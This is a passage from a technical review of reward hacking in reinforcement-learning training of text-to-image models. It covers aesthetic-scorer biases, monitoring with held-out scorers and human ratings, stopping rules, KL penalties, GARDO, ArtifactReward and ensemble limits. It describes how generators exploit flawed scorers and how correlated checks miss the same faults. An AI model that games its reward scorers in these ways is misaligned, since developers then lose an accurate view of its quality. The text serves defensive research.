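These figures have a serious weakness because the same predictor supplies the reward and measures the errors. A model that learned to exploit the predictor's flaws would show the same improvement as one that learned to convey emotion. The neutral-reference penalty, CLIPScore and CLIP-IQA offer only limited protection against this because, like the predictor, they rely on CLIP.

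The best independent evidence is a study in which 30 volunteers each rated 50 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well the pictures conveyed the target emotion and how well they matched the prompt.

| Model | Emotion | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EmotiCrafter | 3.67 | 2.72 |
| Emotion reward only | 4.15 | 3.58 |
| Emotion reward and neutral reference | 4.32 | 4.45 |

People thought the system with the neutral reference conveyed emotion better, although the predictor scored the emotion-only version as closer to the target. The emotion-only version may have gained some of its extra accuracy by exploiting the predictor in ways viewers couldn't see. But the volunteers saw the prompt and rated emotion and prompt match together, so a halo effect could also have raised the emotion ratings of pictures that matched the prompt well. Although the study used only ten prompts, the difference in prompt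 match, 0.87 points on a five-point scale, is large enough to be convincing.

### Emotional impact against neutrality

Some conflicts between scores follow directly from how researchers define them. Das, Narsupalli and colleagues (2025), in *ŸINŸANG-ALIGN*, propose six pairs of competing goals for image generators, one of which is emotional impact against neutrality. They measure emotional impact as the intensity of the strongest emotion that a classifier detects, averaged over a set of pictures. Their neutrality score is

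neutrality = 1 − intensity of the strongest emotion.

The two scores for a single picture therefore add up to 1, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. No picture can dominate another on these two scores, so every picture is on the Pareto front and training can't find a better compromise.

Das and colleagues combine the two scores with weights of 0.3 for impact and 0.7 for neutrality, which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4 × impact, so the picture with the least emotional impact always scores highest. In their example, "A post-disaster scene", a picture with an impact of 0.2 gets 0.62 and one with an impact of 1.0 gets 0.30. A news agency might want that result, but a charity appealing for donations would not. The impact score also doesn't depend on which emotion is strongest, so a cheerful playground could get the same impact score as a melancholy one.

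Their training experiment is more informative because it compares emotional impact with scores that are defined separately. They used DPO to train one model for each of six goals. Training for emotional impact raised that score by 40% and artistic freedom by 15%, but lowered faithfulness to the prompt by 20% and cultural sensitivity by 10%. The loss of faithfulness agrees with the drift that Dang and colleagues describe. However, the target score rose by exactly 40% in all six runs, and nearly every other change is a multiple of five, so the figures look rounded or rescaled and are best treated as rough indications of direction.

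A neutrality score would be more useful if it measured, for instance, whether people think a picture takes sides, rather than how little emotion it conveys. A photograph of a flooded street can be harrowing and still impartial, so a generator trained on separate labels for emotion and neutrality could improve on both.

### Sad and ugly pictures that the prompt asks for

An aesthetic scorer can also favour a picture that doesn't follow the prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion. They then compared a picture made from the original caption with one that followed the rewritten prompt. HPSv3, the successor to HPS v2, scored both against the rewritten prompt, so the intentionally unattractive picture should have scored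 higher. In three pairs that the paper prints, it scored lower.

| What the rewritten prompt asked for | Conventional picture | Requested picture |
|---|---|---|
| An oppressive scene | 14.56 | 11.89 |
| Smudged, broken and warped objects | 10.43 | 6.50 |
| A dark, noisy, low-quality image | 11.56 | 0.17 |

These pairs are illustrations and don't show how common the problem is. Guo and colleagues reported the same bias when they edited existing pictures and when they scored real abstract art. They also scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which got 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically get 10 to 15. That comparison is less persuasive because an 1893 painting differs from most AI-generated pictures in many ways besides its mood.

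The evidence is stronger for ugliness than for sadness because many of the rewritten prompts ask for technical faults. But Guo and colleagues argue that many scorers favour strong positive emotions, and they call the result "toxic positivity". This is plausible because Brielmann and Pelli found that people tend to rate pleasant photographs as more beautiful, and a scorer trained on such ratings will probably learn the same preference.

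Group normalisation removes only part of the problem. If a scorer took one point off every picture made for a sad prompt, normalisation would cancel the deduction. But HPSv3 scored the conventional picture higher when both had the same prompt, and normalisation does not remove that difference. For the melancholy playground, an aesthetic scorer with this bias would give the least gloomy picture in every group the highest score, working against the emotion scorer. The developer might conclude that beauty and melancholy conflict, when the conflict comes from the aesthetic scorer's bias against gloom.

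HPSv3's data selection probably adds to the bias. Raters had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering reduces noise, but it also removes pictures that people disagree about, which are likely to include unconventional art.

Guo and colleagues accept that a model may aim for general appeal when the user hasn't asked for anything else, but they object to it overriding an explicit request. They say the scorers are not technical failures because they work as their developers intended. That seems too generous an assessment of a scorer like HPSv3, which takes the prompt as an input. If a user requests a dark, noisy image and the scorer rates a bright, clean one higher, it has failed to judge how well the image matches the prompt, which it is supposed to consider.

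### Attractive and sexualised people

Preference scorers also favour good-looking people. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, first looked for this bias in human judgments. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. They compared only the real photographs so that the quality of the AI images couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to rank faces higher if they found them more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

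The researchers then tested the scorers by using an image editor to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces. This produced 16,000 pictures. The table shows how closely the strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with each score.

| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
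| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

PickScore also rose with youth (0.56) and lipstick (0.51), and HPS v2.1 fell as faces became chubbier (−0.58). The LAION predictor and CLIP, which weren't trained on people's choices between generated images, showed no comparable bias towards attractiveness. ImageReward's bias was weaker, perhaps because its raters' instructions emphasised fidelity and fit to the prompt over personal taste. Editing a face to look more attractive may also change its apparent age or make-up, so the correlations don't fully isolate attractiveness.

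A biased scorer changes what the generator makes. Mannering and colleagues found that generation guided by preference scorers shifted faces towards younger and more feminine ones. This guidance could override a prompt that explicitly asked for an unattractive face, reducing semantic fit as well as variety. The scorers also rated an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) above an unattractive one from the much newer GPT-Image-2, despite visible flaws in the older model's picture.

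These experiments used only faces and didn't measure clothing, pose or nudity, so they don't show that preference scorers make people more sexualised. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI，为什么总在画美女？* (2026), describes an unnamed 2024 paper in which training on PickScore increased sexual images even for prompts with no sexual content. Its explanation is plausible, since PickScore's training data included many sexual prompts despite moderation. But the account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is much weaker evidence than there is for attractiveness. A direct test would generate images from neutral prompts before and after training on PickScore, and count the sexual ones with a classifier not used in the training.

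## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

Training scores usually keep rising while a model exploits them, so the developer can't use them to detect the problem. The developer needs other evidence and should collect it from the first training step.

### A monitoring routine

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts, including some that ask for sad, plain or ugly pictures, and fixes the starting noise for each. Every 100 steps or so, the current model makes pictures from the same prompts and noise. The developer can then compare each picture with the original model's version, which makes small changes easier to detect.

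The log should begin with the raw score on every axis. GRPO's advantages can't replace these scores, because they average zero in every group no matter how good the pictures are. Nor can a sum, because it can hide a loss on one axis. If the aesthetic score rises by 0.3 and semantic fit falls by 0.1, the sum rises by 0.2, even though 0.1 is a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer should also record what share of pictures got worse on each axis, which an average doesn't show.

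The next safeguard is to evaluate with held-out scorers, at least one for each trained axis, that use different encoders and human labels from the training scorers. A single held-out scorer may miss damage that another detects. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty. The CLIP score rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

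Measuring variety requires generating several pictures per prompt. Li and colleagues used two measures that detect different losses of variety. Cosine distance falls when subjects and layouts become alike, while the second measure, based on a geometric mean, reacts strongly to near-duplicates. For example, distances of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.32.

The developer should also log the KL divergence from the original model and plot the scores against it, which makes it fairer to compare runs that learn at different speeds. If the divergence grows quickly while the held-out scores barely improve, the model is changing a lot for little benefit.

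At every check, someone should look at the 50 highest-scoring pictures on each axis, where exploits are most likely to appear, along with a random sample. Ban and colleagues distinguish faults visible in a single picture, such as garbled text, from drift that shows only in comparison with the original model's picture for the same prompt. For example, one glossy portrait looks normal, but 50 portraits that are all glossier than the original model's versions suggest a problem. They also use both the single-picture check and the comparison as rewards.

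The most expensive check is a blind comparison, in which people choose between pictures from the original and current models without knowing which model made each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also says that held-out human judgments are necessary because a high reward score is not enough. Each person should judge only one axis, to limit halo effects. With 400 comparisons per axis, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so smaller changes will be hard to detect.

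### Testing the scorers again

A developer may also want to check whether the scorers still work on the trained model's pictures, for example by testing whether each scorer separates successful pictures from failed ones. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a scorer can do worse on this test simply because the generator has improved.

Suppose a picture succeeds only if it fits the prompt and has no deformities. A perfect semantic scorer gives 1 to every picture that fits and 0 to the rest. The chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, with a tie counting as half, is

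1 − q/2,

where q is the share of failures that do fit the prompt. If q is 0.2 early in training, the scorer gets 0.90. Later, when almost every picture fits the prompt and most failures are deformed, q might be 0.96. The same perfect scorer then gets 0.52, barely better than chance. In an experiment with maths problems, an exact check of the answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.52 in this way.

Retraining a scorer for one quality on overall verdicts can make it worse at judging that quality. In a test on written comments, an annoyance scorer ranked 67.9% of pairs correctly on annoyance but only 44.2% on the overall outcome, which also depended on gratitude. Mixing in a gratitude score raised accuracy on the overall outcome to 68.1% but lowered accuracy on annoyance to 57.0%, so choosing a scorer by its overall accuracy would have meant choosing the one that was worse at judging annoyance.

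Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each scorer on outputs that fail on the axis it scores, and keeping those outputs in the data used to update it. Labeling new outputs correctly isn't enough, because once the model stops drawing the wrong object, its outputs no longer include examples of that mistake.

### When to stop

Training should stop when a score the model is trained on keeps rising while a held-out scorer or human ratings show a decline on the same axis. A decline on another axis may be a real trade-off, which the developer can address by changing the weight given to each score.

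In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this pattern in language models. To avoid paying for human ratings at every step, they used a "gold-standard" scorer in place of human raters and trained a proxy on its judgments. They found that optimising the proxy too far can lower the gold-standard score.

| Step | Trained aesthetic score | Held-out aesthetic score | Human wins against the original |
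|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 4.10 | – |
| 300 | 5.75 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 600 | 6.00 | 4.25 | 61% |
| 900 | 6.20 | 4.15 | 57% |
| 1,200 | 6.35 | 3.95 | 48% |

With 400 comparisons at each check, the drop from 61% to 57% could be chance, but the drop to 48% almost certainly isn't. The developer should stop at step 1,200 and return to the model from step 600. Requiring two bad checks in a row avoids ending a run because of noise, but it wastes some training.

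*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so waiting for the trained score to level off would be a mistake. The paper adds that a stopping rule for prompt optimisation needs a protected source of evidence. Choosing a checkpoint requires similar protection. If a developer picks the best of 50 checkpoints by a held-out score, some of that checkpoint's lead will be luck, so the final comparison should use new prompts and raters.

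Choosing when to stop training is harder with several scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that different scores stop being useful at different points, so any single stopping time may be too late for one and too early for another. Training a separate expert for each score avoids this problem during the experts' own training, because the developer can stop each one at a different time.

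### The cost of a KL penalty

A KL penalty slows exploitation but also slows useful learning. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, to 0.56 with β = 0.01 and to 0.41 with β = 0.04. The model also generalized less well with the stronger penalty. On prompts for ten objects, which it had not been trained to draw, accuracy was 0.09, compared with 0.28 without a penalty.

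Liang and colleagues concluded that the penalty mainly delays exploitation. Results from He and colleagues with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, suggest that the penalty can do more than delay exploitation. Without a penalty, the GenEval score reached 0.94, and HPSv3 fell from the original model's 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, GenEval reached 0.90 after three times as many steps, and HPSv3 rose slightly to 10.04.

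However, HPSv3 had been 11.51 at step 400 of the penalised run, so quality was already declining. Variety also fell from 21.84 to 13.70, not far above the 11.78 without a penalty. The penalty preserved much more quality at similar accuracy, but it did little to prevent the loss of variety, and training still had to be stopped in time.

### GARDO: a selective penalty

The usual penalty applies to every picture, including those that deserve their high scores. GARDO applies it only where the trained score looks unreliable. He and colleagues train on one score and use the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to check it. For each picture, the program calculates

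uncertainty = share of the batch it beats on the trained score − average share it beats on the two checking scores.

Suppose a picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.70, the difference between its text accuracy figure and the average of the other two. A picture that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has an uncertainty of 0.10. At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. The program increases that share by a tenth if the batch's average uncertainty rises above every value in a window of 20 epochs, and cuts it by a tenth if the average falls below them all.

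GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a small limit, or after 100 steps at most. This keeps the penalty from holding the model near its starting point indefinitely. As in MapReduce LoRA, the penalty then no longer measures drift from the original model, so the developer needs to log that drift separately.

A third component rewards variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with embeddings from the image network DINOv3. If two pictures each have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.20, the second gets four times as much weight. Negative advantages don't change, so the model can't benefit from making strange but bad pictures. Because these distances are usually well below 1, the formula as printed also shrinks positive advantages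 relative to negative ones.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. The run with a KL penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but leaving it out made little difference on its own.

| Training | GenEval | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 28.2 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 28.4 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
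| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 28.7 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 28.6 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 29.4 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as penalty-free GRPO and avoided most of the damage to quality, though its PickScore and HPSv3 scores still ended slightly below the original model's. GRPO with the ordinary penalty preserved quality better but reached a much lower GenEval score. The GARDO paper also reports aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen measures, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both scorers to decide which pictures to penalise.

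Longer training brought back some of the harm. When He and colleagues trained GARDO on text accuracy, that score rose from 0.92 at step 600 to 0.96 at step 1,400. Over the same period, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60, below the original model's 0.63.

Li and colleagues tested GARDO on FLUX.1-dev to compare it with their own method. When trained on GenEval, GARDO scored lower than Flow-GRPO (0.923 against 0.943), but its outputs were more varied (0.238 against 0.201). When trained on PickScore, its outputs were barely more varied (0.212 against 0.209) and its PickScore was lower. Each training iteration took 2 to 4% longer.

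Training on several axes makes it harder to choose the checking scorers. A picture of a melancholy playground may deserve a high emotion score and a low aesthetic one, so disagreement between those two scorers doesn't show that either is wrong. A better gate would compare each trained scorer with others for the same axis, but He and colleagues trained on only one score at a time, so they didn't test this with several trained axes.

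### ArtifactReward: a scorer for a known fault

If the same fault keeps appearing during monitoring, the developer can build a scorer for it. Hong and colleagues did this for the deformed objects that appeared in all their Janus-Pro runs. Their scorer, ArtifactReward, uses the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with its weights unchanged. They asked the model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score.

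About 200 pictures, some with artifacts and some without, were enough to improve the wording of the question. The program found examples where the current wording led to wrong answers, had a language model analyse the errors and write new versions, and kept the versions that gave the highest probability to the correct labels. The original question was a single line, and an improved version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

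On the 202 test pairs, ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80, with ties counting as half and a margin of error of about six percentage points. ImageReward scored 0.68, HPS 0.53 and the LAION aesthetic predictor 0.42. ArtifactReward could be less accurate on generators that make different kinds of mistakes.

The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, before and after Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each training reward.

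| Original reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Object detector | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| Prompt match | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

Realism improved in every case. The aesthetic score fell only when HPS was part of the reward, which supports Hong and colleagues' explanation that the lost points came from exaggerated colour. If so, the loss may be acceptable, though a developer would need human ratings to be sure.

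Once ArtifactReward is part of the training reward, it is no longer a held-out scorer, and the model can learn to exploit it too. Developers should therefore keep a separate set of labelled faults for testing. They should also check prompts that call for odd lighting or strange objects, because ArtifactReward might count these as errors even though its question makes an exception for artistic style.

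### A critic for each score

GRPO gives every denoising step the same credit, and adding the scores together hides which one changed. Liang and colleagues instead train a critic, a network that predicts the final scores from a partly denoised picture. The critic starts as a copy of the generator and has a separate small output network, or head, for each score.

The basic credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

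credit = predicted score after the step − predicted score before it.

At the last step, the real score replaces the prediction. Suppose a step raises the predicted semantic score from 0.50 to 0.70 and lowers the predicted aesthetic score from 6.0 to 5.9. The step's semantic credit is +0.20 and its aesthetic credit is −0.1, so the critic's predictions show which step changed which score. The full method also uses predictions from later steps to reduce errors.

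When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, using separate heads instead of one shared head raised GenEval from 0.424 to 0.499, HPS from 0.314 to 0.344 and CLIP from 0.280 to 0.290. A shared head has to predict scores that differ in both scale and meaning.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with the critics produced much higher GenEval scores than GRPO but lower scores on HPS (0.313 against 0.339) and CLIP (0.277 against 0.280). The joint runs divided their prompts among three tasks, so they provide little evidence about pictures that must score well on three axes at once.

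Using a critic requires a second large network, which must be trained briefly before the generator starts to learn. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, skipping this training reduced the GenEval score from 0.639 to 0.542. A critic also doesn't correct a flawed scorer. More precise credit can help the generator more quickly learn a real skill or find a loophole, and Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early.

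### Limits on each score

Moskovitz and colleagues try to stop each score at the level where further gains become harmful, which they call its proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's words matched a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and variety.

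When the model was trained on each score alone, the quality measure rose and then fell. The score at which quality peaked was its proxy point. Quality estimates based on all the runs showed that the best combination of the two scores didn't match their separate proxy points, so the safe level for one score depends on the other. In image training, an aesthetic score of 6.3 might be safe alone but too high when an emotion scorer is also pushing the model toward darker colours.

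The most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to the original while bringing each score to its target:

minimise KL(trained model ‖ starting model), subject to average score i = θᵢ for every axis i.

Each score has a weight μᵢ that changes during training:

new μᵢ = old μᵢ + η × (θᵢ − average score i).

With η = 0.5 and an aesthetic target of 6.2, the weight rises by 0.2 when the average is 5.8 and falls by 0.1 when the average is 6.4. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues passed the weight through a function that kept it between −1 and 1.

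This method gave better final quality than a fixed weighted sum and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets set 10% too low sped up early progress but reduced final quality, while targets set 10% too high allowed the model to exploit the scores. Targets from the combined estimate worked better than those from the two separate proxy points.

The main drawback is that finding the targets took ten preliminary runs. A second version searched for them during one longer run, but it still needed regular access to the true quality measure, which for images would mean asking people to judge them. The limits also apply to average scores, so a model could meet an aesthetic target of 6.2 by mixing pictures that exploit the scorer and get 7.0 with poor ones that get 5.4.

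Later work extends parts of this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a learned language-model scorer and uses a gold-standard scorer to find the proxy point. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for some objectives and lets users choose weights for others.

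That second paper also provides a last-iterate guarantee, which covers the final model in a run, usually the one a developer releases. The standard guarantee for Moskovitz and colleagues' method covers only the average of all the models in the run. Developers still have to choose the limits, and a minimum alone won't stop a score from going too high.

### Why several scorers can miss the same fault

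Another common defence is to use several scorers, called an ensemble, for one axis. The reward can be their average score, their lowest score, or a score with a penalty subtracted when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models in tests with a gold-standard scorer.

They help much less when their members make the same mistakes. If K scorers each have an error variance of s² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

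s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If each scorer's error has a standard deviation of 1, averaging five scorers with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five scorers reduces it only to 0.82, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 0.77. Training can make this worse because it favours pictures that all the scorers overrate.

Hong and colleagues show four of their test pairs with scores from HPS, the object detector and the prompt-match scorer. HPS scored the deformed picture higher in all four. The detector gave both pictures the same score every time, and the prompt-match scorer did so three times and scored the deformed picture higher once. Averaging these scores would reward deformity in every pair, and using the lowest of the three would never penalise it.

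A gate like GARDO's has the same weakness. If the checking scorers also overrate a deformed picture, the picture's uncertainty stays low and the KL penalty doesn't apply. ArtifactReward, by contrast, ranked all four pairs correctly, with scores that included 0.79 for the handbag and 0.44 for the toaster. Adding another general preference scorer may change very little, so a developer choosing a new scorer should test it on the faults that the current ones miss.

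### From symptom to remedy

If a trained score rises while a held-out score for the same axis falls, the model is probably exploiting the trained scorer. The pictures with the largest gap between the two scores should show how. The developer should then return to an earlier checkpoint and add a targeted scorer if the fault is easy to name, or a stronger or selective KL penalty if it isn't.

When one axis improves and another gets worse, and people agree with the scorers about both changes, the cause is probably a real trade-off. Adding more scorers won't resolve it, but it might help to change the weights, set a minimum level for the weaker axis or use separate experts.

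Sometimes every automatic score improves but people prefer the original model's pictures. Either the scorers share an error or none of them measures what people dislike. The developer can ask raters to explain their preference, use their reasons to collect a few hundred examples of the fault, and test each scorer on them. If every scorer fails, the developer needs to add a new one or rewrite the question given to an existing vision-language model.

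If variety falls while quality scores hold steady, this suggests that the model is producing only a few kinds of pictures that reliably score well. Generating ten pictures per prompt from different starting noise will confirm it. GARDO's variety term and Li and colleagues' TMPO each address this problem directly.

If new people or objects appear as the emotion score rises, the model may be changing the content to create the mood. A neutral reference picture, like the one Dang and colleagues used, makes such changes visible and can help limit them. The developer should still check that the pictures convey the emotion.

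A score may stop improving early because the KL penalty is too strong, the reference model is outdated, or an easier axis is competing with it. A short run on that score alone, with the same penalty, can help separate these causes. If the score still stalls, the developer can weaken the penalty or update the reference model. If it improves, per-axis normalisation or separate critics are better options.
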